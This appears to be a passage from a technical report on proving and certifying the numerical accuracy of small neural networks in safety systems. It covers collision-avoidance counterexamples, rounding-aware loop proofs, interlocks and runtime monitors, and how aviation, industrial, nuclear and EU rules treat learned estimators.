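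To make the problem as easy as possible for the system, the analysis assumes perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. It defines a collision as the aircraft being at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

The method rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them, so each region of states contains only a finite number of cases. It then works backwards from the collision states, which it divides into 1.27 million sets. For each set, the program finds the states from which the networks' advice leads there one second later, then repeats the step from those states. If no earlier states remain, the set is unreachable. If the chain goes back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the program has found a collision.

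It usually found one in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. They describe four cases:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into the path. |
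| 964 | 1,198 | The system kept ordering a right turn in the last seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the collision. |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. |

The program proved that no collision was possible when the aircraft's own speed was restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It applies only to the version with rounded inputs, and it checks the separation only once a second.

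Random testing would probably have missed these problems. Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, so a zero-failure test with 30,000 of these encounters would have a 71% chance of passing. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one encounter in 21 million ended in a collision.

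A perfect fit to the look-up tables might not have prevented the first collision. The networks cover the same limited range as the tables, so a network that matched every entry could still have ordered the turn too late. The fourth case looks more like a fault of the network. The advice switched when the intruder's relative angle passed from −180° to 180°, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

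Bak and Tran don't report running the same encounters with the original tables, so we can't tell from their study which collisions the tables would also have caused. Accuracy at the table points means only that the networks give the same advice as the tables there, whether or not that advice is safe.

Rounding the inputs means the network's behaviour between the rounded points no longer matters, as in the 2026 design that accepts only discrete inputs. The method also works for a network of any size or type, because the program only has to run the network.

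### Loop proofs that include rounding

Most loop proofs assume the network runs in exact arithmetic. *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar, 2024) presents Nexus, a tool that connects a loop proof to the code that will run. The engineer chooses an error limit, and Nexus adds it to the network's output at every step of a reachability analysis. If the loop is safe, Nexus passes the same limit to Aster, the fixed-point tool described in the previous section.

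In one example, a network has to keep a pendulum upright on a moving cart for one second, or 20 control steps. The cart must stay within 0.2 of its central position. The analysis shows that it stays between 0.07 and 0.11, so Aster needs to guarantee the network's accuracy only in that range. A loop proof can shrink the operating domain as well as set the tolerance.

Harikishan and colleagues tried 12 control problems with two error limits:

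| Result | Limit of 10⁻³ | Limit of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Loop proved safe | 7 | 8 |
| Loop reported unsafe | 3 | 2 |
| Analysis failed | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed-point code produced | 5 | 7 |

Increasing the precision a hundredfold changed the safety result for only one problem, in which a car has to climb a hill. The two failures happened because the enclosures grew too large, and a more precise network wouldn't fix that. The extra code in the last column is partly due to a different setting that let Aster start with more bits.

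These proofs cover only a limited time. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, used invariants to cover unlimited time. They illustrate the problem using a robot that moves towards a wall. The robot is at distance p from the wall, and every T seconds it chooses a non-negative velocity v. The rule Tv ≤ p is safe in exact arithmetic because the robot cannot travel further than p before it chooses again.

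Any error in the velocity makes the rule unsafe. A robot at the wall should choose v = 0, but an error can still push it forward. Stopping earlier only postpones the collision, because errors can keep pushing the robot forward and it can't back up. In the earlier formula, ρ is 1, so no level of precision is enough. Letting the robot reverse fixes this. If the error in v is at most δ, the robot can choose any v with T(v + δ) ≤ p, including a negative one.

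The title refers to a game between two players. Demon chooses the commands, and Angel chooses the errors and tries to cause an accident. A control rule is robust if Demon always has a permitted command that keeps the system safe whatever Angel does. Teuber and colleagues first check that the rule is robust. They then use a verifier to prove that the network's command is safe for every error up to δ, at every state in the invariant.

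A simple formula for controlling the robot is provably safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the velocity. A 32-bit version of the formula had a rounding error of at most 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ and took 68 clock cycles. A version with at most 17 bits took 30 cycles and stayed within the 0.25 limit, so safety did not require the 32-bit version's extra accuracy.

They also applied the method to three sets of existing or newly trained networks:

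| Networks | Proof without errors | Proof with errors | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous acceleration | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 31–32 bits |
| Cruise control, three possible actions | 59 seconds | 1 minute | 29–32 bits |
| Vertical collision avoidance, two networks | 16 and 19 minutes | 19 and 27 minutes | up to 42 bits |

The continuous cruise control keeps a car behind the one in front. An earlier safety proof assumed that the car braked at exactly its maximum rate, so braking even slightly less could cause a crash. Teuber and colleagues changed the rule to leave a margin and proved the network safe with an acceleration error of up to 1.0. When the controller instead chooses among three actions, even a tiny error can flip the choice for inputs near a boundary between actions, so they had to prove that either choice is safe there, which they did for errors of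 up to 0.01.

For vertical collision avoidance, the proof covers only the networks that run after an advisory not to climb or not to descend. The full set of networks is unsafe even in exact arithmetic. The method also needs a model of the plant and a control rule already proved safe, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

### CERN's cooling-tower controller

CERN's work on a cooling tower for the Large Hadron Collider shows how far an industrial project can be from a proof of the full control loop. The tower has to keep its outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible. A predictive controller can do this, but it needs too much memory and computing power for the tower's programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues,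 2023) studies a preliminary neural network that imitates the predictive controller. The network has four hidden layers of eight units each and chooses the fan speed and one of three operating modes (ventilation, showering or bypass).

They listed six properties to check:

1. The network can select each of the three modes for some input.
2. It can produce fan speeds in each of four ranges.
3. In ventilation mode, the fan speed stays between 60% and 100%.
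4. If the tower is in ventilation mode and all the temperatures rise, it stays in ventilation mode.
5. No output that should always be positive turns negative, which would indicate an overflow.
6. A slight change of the inputs doesn't change the mode.

The sixth can't hold everywhere, because the network has to switch modes somewhere. Engineers can still use its counterexamples to find the boundaries between the modes.

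Lopez-Miguel and colleagues checked the PLC program itself with PLCverif, a tool that translates it for a general software verifier. To limit the number of cases, they restricted the temperatures to one decimal place. They also tried nnenum, a specialised network verifier, but it accepted only one output. They had to split the network in two and leave out its final softmax step, which turns scores into probabilities. After the split, they couldn't check the third property, which involves both outputs. Two other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, failed because of compatibility problems.

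None of the six properties limits the difference between the network and the predictive controller or requires the water to stay within its temperature limits. Verifying the temperature limits would require a model of the tower. Fink and colleagues report that general software verification scales poorly to networks that are deep or have many inputs. However, it can find mistakes engineers make when translating a network into PLC code.

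### Interlocks that don't rely on the network

Engineers can avoid most of this work if a simpler system can take over from the network. In the Simplex architecture, the network controls the plant in normal operation, with a simple, verifiable controller as backup. A small program called a runtime monitor checks the plant at every step and switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the plant safe. The simplest version is a safety interlock that shuts the plant down.

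Suppose that, unlike in the trip example, a thermocouple measures the component's temperature to within 2 °C. The heater can raise the temperature by at most 3 °C between checks, whatever the network commands. After the interlock switches the heater off, the temperature can rise by another 4 °C. An interlock that acts at 600 − 2 − 3 − 4 = 591 °C keeps the component below its limit.

The network's error doesn't appear in this calculation, so engineers no longer have to bound it between samples, analyse the network's rounding or verify its code. They still have to show that the sensor, the monitor and the backup work, that the plant can't heat up faster than they assumed, and that a fault in the network's computer can't disable the interlock. A bad network then causes needless shutdowns, so its precision affects how well the plant runs but not whether it is safe.

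A monitor can use the same formulas as a loop proof. Teuber and colleagues build on ModelPlex, a tool that derives a condition each command must satisfy for the plant to stay in its invariant. A verifier can prove in advance that the network satisfies this condition for every input, or a monitor can check it for the current input at every step. The monitor's check is much easier, but it must use measured values, so the condition needs a margin for sensor error. Teuber and colleagues mention VeriPhy, a system that surrounds an unverified controller with such checks and a fallback, as an option when nobody can verify the network directly.

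This design needs a reliably safe backup action. Switching off the heating is usually an option in a plant, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. In one of Bak and Tran's cases, the collision-avoidance system itself caused the collision.

### When the interlock's input is the learned estimate

In the actual trip example, the interlock acts on the network's estimate. If that estimate is too low and the interlock fails to trip, a separate processor or a fully verified backup controller won't help, because neither gets a signal to act. The network's worst-case error is again part of the safety argument.

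A monitor can at least check that the network is working inside its operating domain. The simplest check compares each input with its approved range and shuts the plant down if any input is outside its range. This catches a broken sensor that reads zero, for example. It misses unusual combinations of inputs that are each within range, such as a high coolant flow together with a pressure that normally occurs only at low flow.

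A stricter check measures the distance from the current input to the nearest training sample. The bound from the section on errors between samples applies to each input separately. With a combined slope limit of 800 °C per unit, an input within 0.005 of a sample has an error at most 4 °C larger than the error at that sample. Engineers then need samples only where the plant normally operates, and the monitor shuts the plant down anywhere else. Alsmeier and colleagues' theorem similarly bounds the error at a single state if a suitable sample is close enough. The check still relies on the assumed slope limits.

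No input check can detect an error inside the approved domain if the bound is wrong. Inputs from the narrow region in the first section, where the network read 12 °C low, would pass a range check. Readings from a sensor whose scale had shifted, as happened at the São Paulo reactor, would also pass if they stayed within the approved range.

A second, independent estimate can reveal some of these errors. Suppose engineers can calculate the component's temperature from the heat that the coolant carries away, with a proven error of at most 25 °C. If the network's error is within its total bound of 9.01 °C, the two estimates can differ by at most about 34 °C, so the monitor can shut the plant down when they differ by more than 35 °C. This check catches every network error above 60 °C, but it could miss the 12 °C error.

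The coarse estimate could operate the interlock by itself, with a threshold of 575 °C. That would be safe without a bound on the network's error, but the coarse estimate can also read 25 °C high, so the plant might shut down at a true temperature of 550 °C. If the plant has to run at 560 °C, it needs the network's estimate and therefore a bound on the network's error. The coarse estimate then protects only against gross faults.

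A second network is a weaker check if it learned from the same samples, for the reason given in the section on testing. Two estimates are less likely to fail together if they use different sensors and different methods, such as a network for one and a heat balance for the other.

Engineers may also be able to base the interlock on different quantities. If they can show that the component can't reach 600 °C while the heating power is below some limit and the coolant is flowing, the interlock can act on measured power and flow instead. They would have to design it for the worst plausible conditions, so it would probably restrict the plant more than an interlock based on an accurate temperature estimate.

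## What certification standards require

Certification is a decision by an authority, or by a body acting for it, that a product meets stated requirements. The manufacturer submits evidence, the authority accepts or rejects it, and the approval covers one identified version of the product. A proof that the temperature network is never off by more than 4 °C should convince anyone who accepts its assumptions. But before certifying the network, an authority would also ask whether 4 °C is the right requirement, whether the proof program is sound, and whether the network in the plant is the one the engineers analysed. An authority can also certify a product without a proof, such as an engine that has completed a set of test runs.

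### Aircraft software under DO-178C

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, dates from 2011. EUROCAE, a European standards body, publishes the equivalent ED-12C. Engineers assign each piece of software a development assurance level (DAL) based on what its failure could cause. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a crash, level D for minor effects, and level E for none.

DO-178C requires the applicant to write an accuracy requirement for each function but does not itself limit numerical error. For levels A to C, reviewers check that the algorithms are accurate, particularly near discontinuities, and that the source code handles fixed-point overflow and floating-point arithmetic correctly. The supplement DO-333 lets applicants replace some tests with formal proofs if the method is sound and they justify its assumptions. An applicant whose verifier assumes exact arithmetic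 would therefore have to account for rounding separately. Even with formal proofs, some tests must run on the target hardware.

DO-178C already allows a requirement such as "the error is at most 4 °C" and a proof that the software meets it. The difficulty is traceability, because at the higher levels engineers must be able to trace each piece of source code to a detailed requirement, and that requirement to a more general one. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that engineers can't do this for a network because people can't interpret its weights. An engineer can explain why a conventional program compares a pressure with a limit, but not why a particular weight in a network is 0.317.

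A second check, structural coverage, also loses its value for neural networks. It measures how much of the program the tests have executed, which helps find untested branches and code that no requirement calls for. In a network, nearly all the arithmetic runs on every input, so one test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, and the network could still be wrong by 100 °C on the next input.

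### What EASA proposes for learned functions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to fill this gap with an approach called learning assurance, which extends the checks from the code to the data and the training. Its rules are still proposals, set out in two main documents (EASA, 2026). A notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025 and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The third issue of EASA's concept paper on AI followed on 3 June 2026.

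The notice covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second notice will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The concept paper, which is non-binding guidance and was open for comments until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

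Several objectives from the earlier issues, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, bear directly on numerical accuracy:

- Applicants choose performance metrics and check the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions (objectives LM-02 and LM-05).
- They provide "quantifiable generalization bounds" for the model (LM-04).
- They document every change between the trained and the deployed model and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour (LM-06).

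The last objective covers conversion to single precision or fixed point. If the processor or the development environment changes after approval, the applicant must also analyse which evidence is still valid. This requirement is similar to the policy of freezing the program and processor together, described in the section on rounding.

LM-04 is harder to meet. In learning theory, a generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, on average. A simple version comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If training picks one of M possible networks using n independent samples, then with confidence 1 − δ the failure rate on new inputs differs from the rate on the training samples by at most

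√(ln(2M/δ)/2n)

A network with 1,000 single-precision weights has up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln M is about 22,000. To limit the difference to one percentage point, the engineers would need about 110 million training samples. If they test one finished network on fresh data instead, M is 1, and about 18,400 samples are enough at 95% confidence. More refined bounds can be much tighter, but they also concern averages over a distribution, so they don't establish the worst-case error that an interlock needs.

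Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis to meet the objective. The MLEAP project, commissioned by EASA and run by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis, looked for practical ways to show generalisation and robustness. A joint study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, examined how formal methods could contribute to learning assurance. If the reference function is computable and has few inputs, a proved worst-case bound would be stronger evidence than a statistical generalisation bound.

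### The operating domain as a substitute for traceability

EASA's approach depends heavily on the operating domain. The applicant describes the operational domain, which is the set of conditions the whole system must handle, and then a more detailed operational design domain for the learned part. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the June concept paper, reports that EASA calls these descriptions a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't trace an output to a requirement can at least show that the input lay within approved limits. The post also reports EASA's view that a learning system has too many possible inputs to verify exhaustively.

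Testing generally cannot cover every input to a learned controller, except when the controller accepts only listed inputs, as some collision-avoidance networks do. A proof can cover a continuous domain without trying each input.

Specifying a range for each input is not enough, because the ranges also allow combinations of readings that never occur in the training data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into a domain for the learned part, and then into the network.

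Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none for functions at levels A or B. An applicant cannot get a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. The June paper would apparently introduce one concession, which *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes as a possible reduction of one level for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, except where a failure would be catastrophic.

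### The FAA's criteria and the first agreed network

When existing rules don't fit a new technology, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works project by project, agreeing with the applicant on acceptable evidence and recording the agreement in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an issue paper for a Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Like the networks in the trip example and the insulin system, it imitates a slower algorithm. Collins submitted a description of the network and its domain, the training data and process, and test results.

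The approved issue paper records how Collins can show compliance. It covers a level D function, and the pilot can ignore the recommendation, so it is weak evidence that the same approach would work for an interlock. (Cofer, one of the three who describe the project, works for Collins.)

The FAA has also told industry which properties of a trained model it wants applicants to specify and demonstrate. Four of them correspond to quantities from earlier sections:

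| FAA's term | Meaning | Related quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | error at the samples |
| Expected error | statistical error in use | average error |
| Sensitivity | change in output when an input changes | slope of the network |
| Data completeness | coverage of the valid inputs by the data | fill distance |

The other two are the model's behaviour inside and outside its domain, and the level of confidence in its outputs.

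An applicant could combine these properties into a guarantee. The section on errors between samples showed that the worst-case error is at most the error at the nearest sample plus (L_N + L_g)h. Precision provides the error at the nearest sample, sensitivity can provide L_N if it is given as a maximum over the domain rather than an average, and data completeness can provide h. The applicant would still need L_g, the slope limit of the reference function, which the model and its data can't provide.

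"Precision" in the FAA's sense is therefore what training to near machine precision improves, and it reduces only the first term.

### The draft standard ED-324

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, a US-based engineering society, is writing a standard that EASA and the FAA could both adopt, as they did with DO-178C. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE lists Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who devised the cell method for fuel gauges, as the committee's secretary.

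*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation to the FAA, limits the standard's first issue to supervised networks that don't change in service, at level C or below. The committee had received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report, published that month, still listed the document as under development (EUROCAE, 2026), and its committee page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

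The draft adds a development process for the learned part between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. Before handing the model over to software development, engineers must ensure that it will perform as it did after training. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers cannot verify this for the software or the hardware alone, so they must compare the trained and implemented models within the integrated system. For the trip network, that would mean comparing N with R on the actual processor.

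The FAA has reservations about the draft because it focuses more on the development process than on the finished model. The criticism seems fair when the finished model can be checked directly. A sound proof of a bound on the trip network's error holds regardless of how the network was trained, and careful training records can't replace that bound.

### Industrial plants and vehicles

Outside aviation, the basic standard for safety electronics is IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only on demand, such as the interlock in the trip example, SIL 2 requires an average probability of failure on demand below 10⁻², and SIL 4 requires one below 10⁻⁴.

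These figures mostly concern random hardware failures. IEC 61508 treats a design mistake as a systematic failure, which has a definite cause that only a change to the design can remove. A network that reads 12 °C low at one operating point fits this definition, since it will do so every time. For systematic failures, the standard lists recommended development techniques, which become stricter at higher SILs. Formal proof is recommended at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommended at SIL 4.

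The 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. This entry concerns programs that use AI to respond to faults while running. It doesn't determine whether a fixed network may calculate a temperature, although people sometimes cite it as a ban on AI.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses learned functions more directly, but it contains no requirements that a product could be certified against. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods that engineers can identify, and class III has no known adequate methods. The report also considers how the system uses the AI, from making safety decisions to having no influence on them. A small temperature network with a computable reference and a proved bound would probably be in class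 I or II, but a network trained on measurements that nobody can repeat would be harder to place.

The ISO/IEC 22440 series is meant to turn this report into requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to cars. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. An approximation error falls under ISO 21448, because the processor can execute every instruction correctly and still return the wrong temperature. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for manufacturers to provide a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence about the requirements, data, tests and monitoring of cars on the road, but it sets no universal error limit.

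Cars also provide the clearest approved examples of learned functions with a safety purpose. Many automatic emergency brakes use neural networks to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. Under UN Regulation 152, authorities approve the braking function by testing whole vehicles on a track and auditing the manufacturer's safety documents, but they don't require a worst-case bound for the network. The driver is still responsible for braking if the system misses something, whereas there may be no one to step in when the interlock in the trip example fails to detect overheating.

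Neither the aviation papers nor the nuclear guidance discussed below describes an approved network whose numerical estimate operates a safety interlock.

### How nuclear engineers set a trip threshold

Nuclear engineers have the most explicit rules for turning measurement errors into a trip threshold, which they call a setpoint. In the United States, Regulatory Guide 1.105 from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an acceptable method. Its 2021 revision endorses the 2018 edition of ISA-67.04.01, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The calculation runs as follows for a value that must not rise too high:

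1. Start from the safety limit and use the accident analysis to find the analytical limit, the value at which protective action must begin. The difference allows for the time the shutdown takes.
2. List every error in the measurement channel, including the sensor, calibration, drift, temperature effects and signal processing.
3. Combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Add errors that depend on each other, and biases, directly.
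4. Subtract the total from the analytical limit. The result is the highest permissible setpoint, and engineers often choose a lower one for extra margin.
5. Test the channel regularly. If its actual trip point has moved further than the calculation allows, find out why.

A learned estimator's error would enter at step 2. What happens at step 3 depends on whether engineers treat it as random. If 600 °C is the analytical limit and the four errors have the bounds used so far (3, 2, 4 and 0.01 °C), there are several possible results:

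| Treated as random | Total error | Setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| all four errors | 5.39 °C | 594.61 °C |
| model and sensor errors | 7.62 °C | 592.38 °C |
| sensor error only | 9.01 °C | 590.99 °C |

The approximation error is a bias because it doesn't vary at random, as the first section explained, and engineers often won't know its sign. The error of the physical model is also mostly a bias, so the last row is the safest choice. If engineers use the first row and all four errors reach their limits in the same direction, the component reaches 603.62 °C before the interlock acts. A smaller margin is still justified in some cases. For example, if the 2 °C sensor bound is the sum of 0.5 °C from each of four independent sensors, the square-root rule reduces it to 1 °C and raises the setpoint to 591.99 °C.

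The NRC's staff has long used a 95/95 criterion for random errors, which calls for 95% confidence that the stated limits contain at least 95% of the errors. This is weaker than a worst-case bound. The largest error in 59 independent random tests can serve as the limit, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. An engineer could test the network 59 times, find no error above 4 °C and claim a 95/95 limit of 4 °C.

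For ordinary instruments, this is more reasonable than it may sound. A protection system often has four channels and trips when any two of them signal a trip. If each channel has an independent 5% chance of exceeding its error limit, the chance that three or more exceed it at once is about 1 in 2,100. But if all four channels run the same network on similar readings, they all make the same approximation error, so the chance that all four exceed the limit at once is still 5%. If the inputs that cause excessive error are the ones that occur during overheating, that chance could be close to 100% when the interlock is needed.

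The NRC already requires applicants to analyse whether a shared software fault could disable several channels. A network would need the same analysis even if its code contained no conventional bugs. For step 5, technicians can feed in stored inputs and check that the network returns the stored outputs, but this would not reveal a change in the network's relation to the plant, such as the one at the São Paulo reactor. They would have to compare the network's estimate with an independent measurement periodically.

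Nuclear regulators have not published separate acceptance criteria for neural networks in protection systems. The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI is about preparing its staff to review such applications. In a 2024 paper, the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts advised developers to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed, and to keep applying existing nuclear safety principles. The British regulator has since published Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report that discusses data-driven behaviour and unexpected behaviour as assurance problems. An applicant would have to show that a learned estimator satisfies the ordinary rules on reliability, independence and setpoints.

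### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a numerical threshold or require a worst-case figure, so a provider might declare only an average error, which may not be appropriate for an interlock. The article also mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

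Under the EU AI Act, a learned safety component can be high-risk if it belongs to a product that needs a third-party assessment under EU product law, or if it helps to run critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

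In aviation, the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems reach aircraft through aviation law, under Article 108 of the Act. EASA's notice of proposed amendment is part of that process.

From 20 January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A network that keeps learning in a factory clearly meets this description. Whether a network with fixed weights does is less clear, because its behaviour came from training but doesn't evolve after delivery. A manufacturer would be wise to settle this with the assessment body early. Even with a fixed network, the control system must meet the Regulation's general requirements for safety and reliability.

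### What each kind of evidence can support

None of these regimes has a simple list of acceptable proofs for networks. The table shows how the kinds of evidence from earlier sections would probably fit:

| Evidence | Aviation | Industrial plant (IEC 61508) | Nuclear setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny training error | supports the FAA's "precision" criterion, but not enough alone | little value alone | no bound for the channel |
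| Random tests on fresh data | expected by EASA within the stated domain | can support a failure rate if the tests resemble real demands | can support a 95/95 limit under the same condition |
| Proved worst-case error | can earn credit as formal analysis | formal proof is a recognised technique | can enter the calculation as a bias |
| Rounding analysis and tests on the target | needed to link the trained and deployed models | needed to verify the installed software | gives the computation error |
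| Independent conventional interlock | may reduce what depends on the network | can keep the network out of the safety function | keeps the network's error out of the trip channel |

The last row is usually the easiest route to approval if an independent measurement exists. For every other row, the applicant has to show that the evidence applies to the installed version and to the conditions in which it will run, because an authority gives a proof for the wrong domain no more weight than a test on the wrong data.

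### Is a fixed network as certifiable as a look-up table?

Zakrzewski argued for the cell method on the grounds that a trained network no longer changes. The ED-324 committee takes a similar position on deployed models. SAE International & EUROCAE write, "Once deployed, an ML model is software", and hold that it is either correct or incorrect.

EASA writes that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The pilots' association ECA goes further in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, calling systems unsuitable for safety-related uses if nobody can understand or track their processing.

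ECA's objection seems too broad for a network with a computable reference. An optimisation program calculates the entries in a large collision-avoidance table, so few people could explain why a particular entry has its value, but they can recompute it and compare. Similarly, if a sound proof shows that a network stays within 4 °C of a physical model everywhere in its domain, the authority doesn't need to understand each weight to know how large the error can be.

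If a table is in a separate data file, DO-178C requires engineers to verify that every element has the correct value. This makes sense for a table entry because it determines the output only at and around one point. A network's weight has no correct value of its own, since many different sets of weights give nearly the same outputs, and changing one weight can change the output across the whole domain. An engineer who corrects a bad table entry only has to recheck its neighbours, but after retraining a network, someone has to repeat the entire proof.

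A table also interpolates between entries by a fixed rule, so its entries determine its behaviour between them. Engineers have to analyse a network's behaviour between tested points separately, which gets much harder as the number of inputs grows.

Zakrzewski's argument therefore works best for small networks that replace a known function, which is the case he had in mind. It is much weaker when the reference is a slow simulator. A network trained on measurements has no complete reference function to be compared with. EASA's attention to the data is most justified for such networks, because the data are the main evidence of what the network should do.

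Aviation standards would currently limit the certification of even a small network with a complete proof. The first issue of ED-324 covers nothing above level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B. A conventional table can already qualify for those levels under DO-178C.
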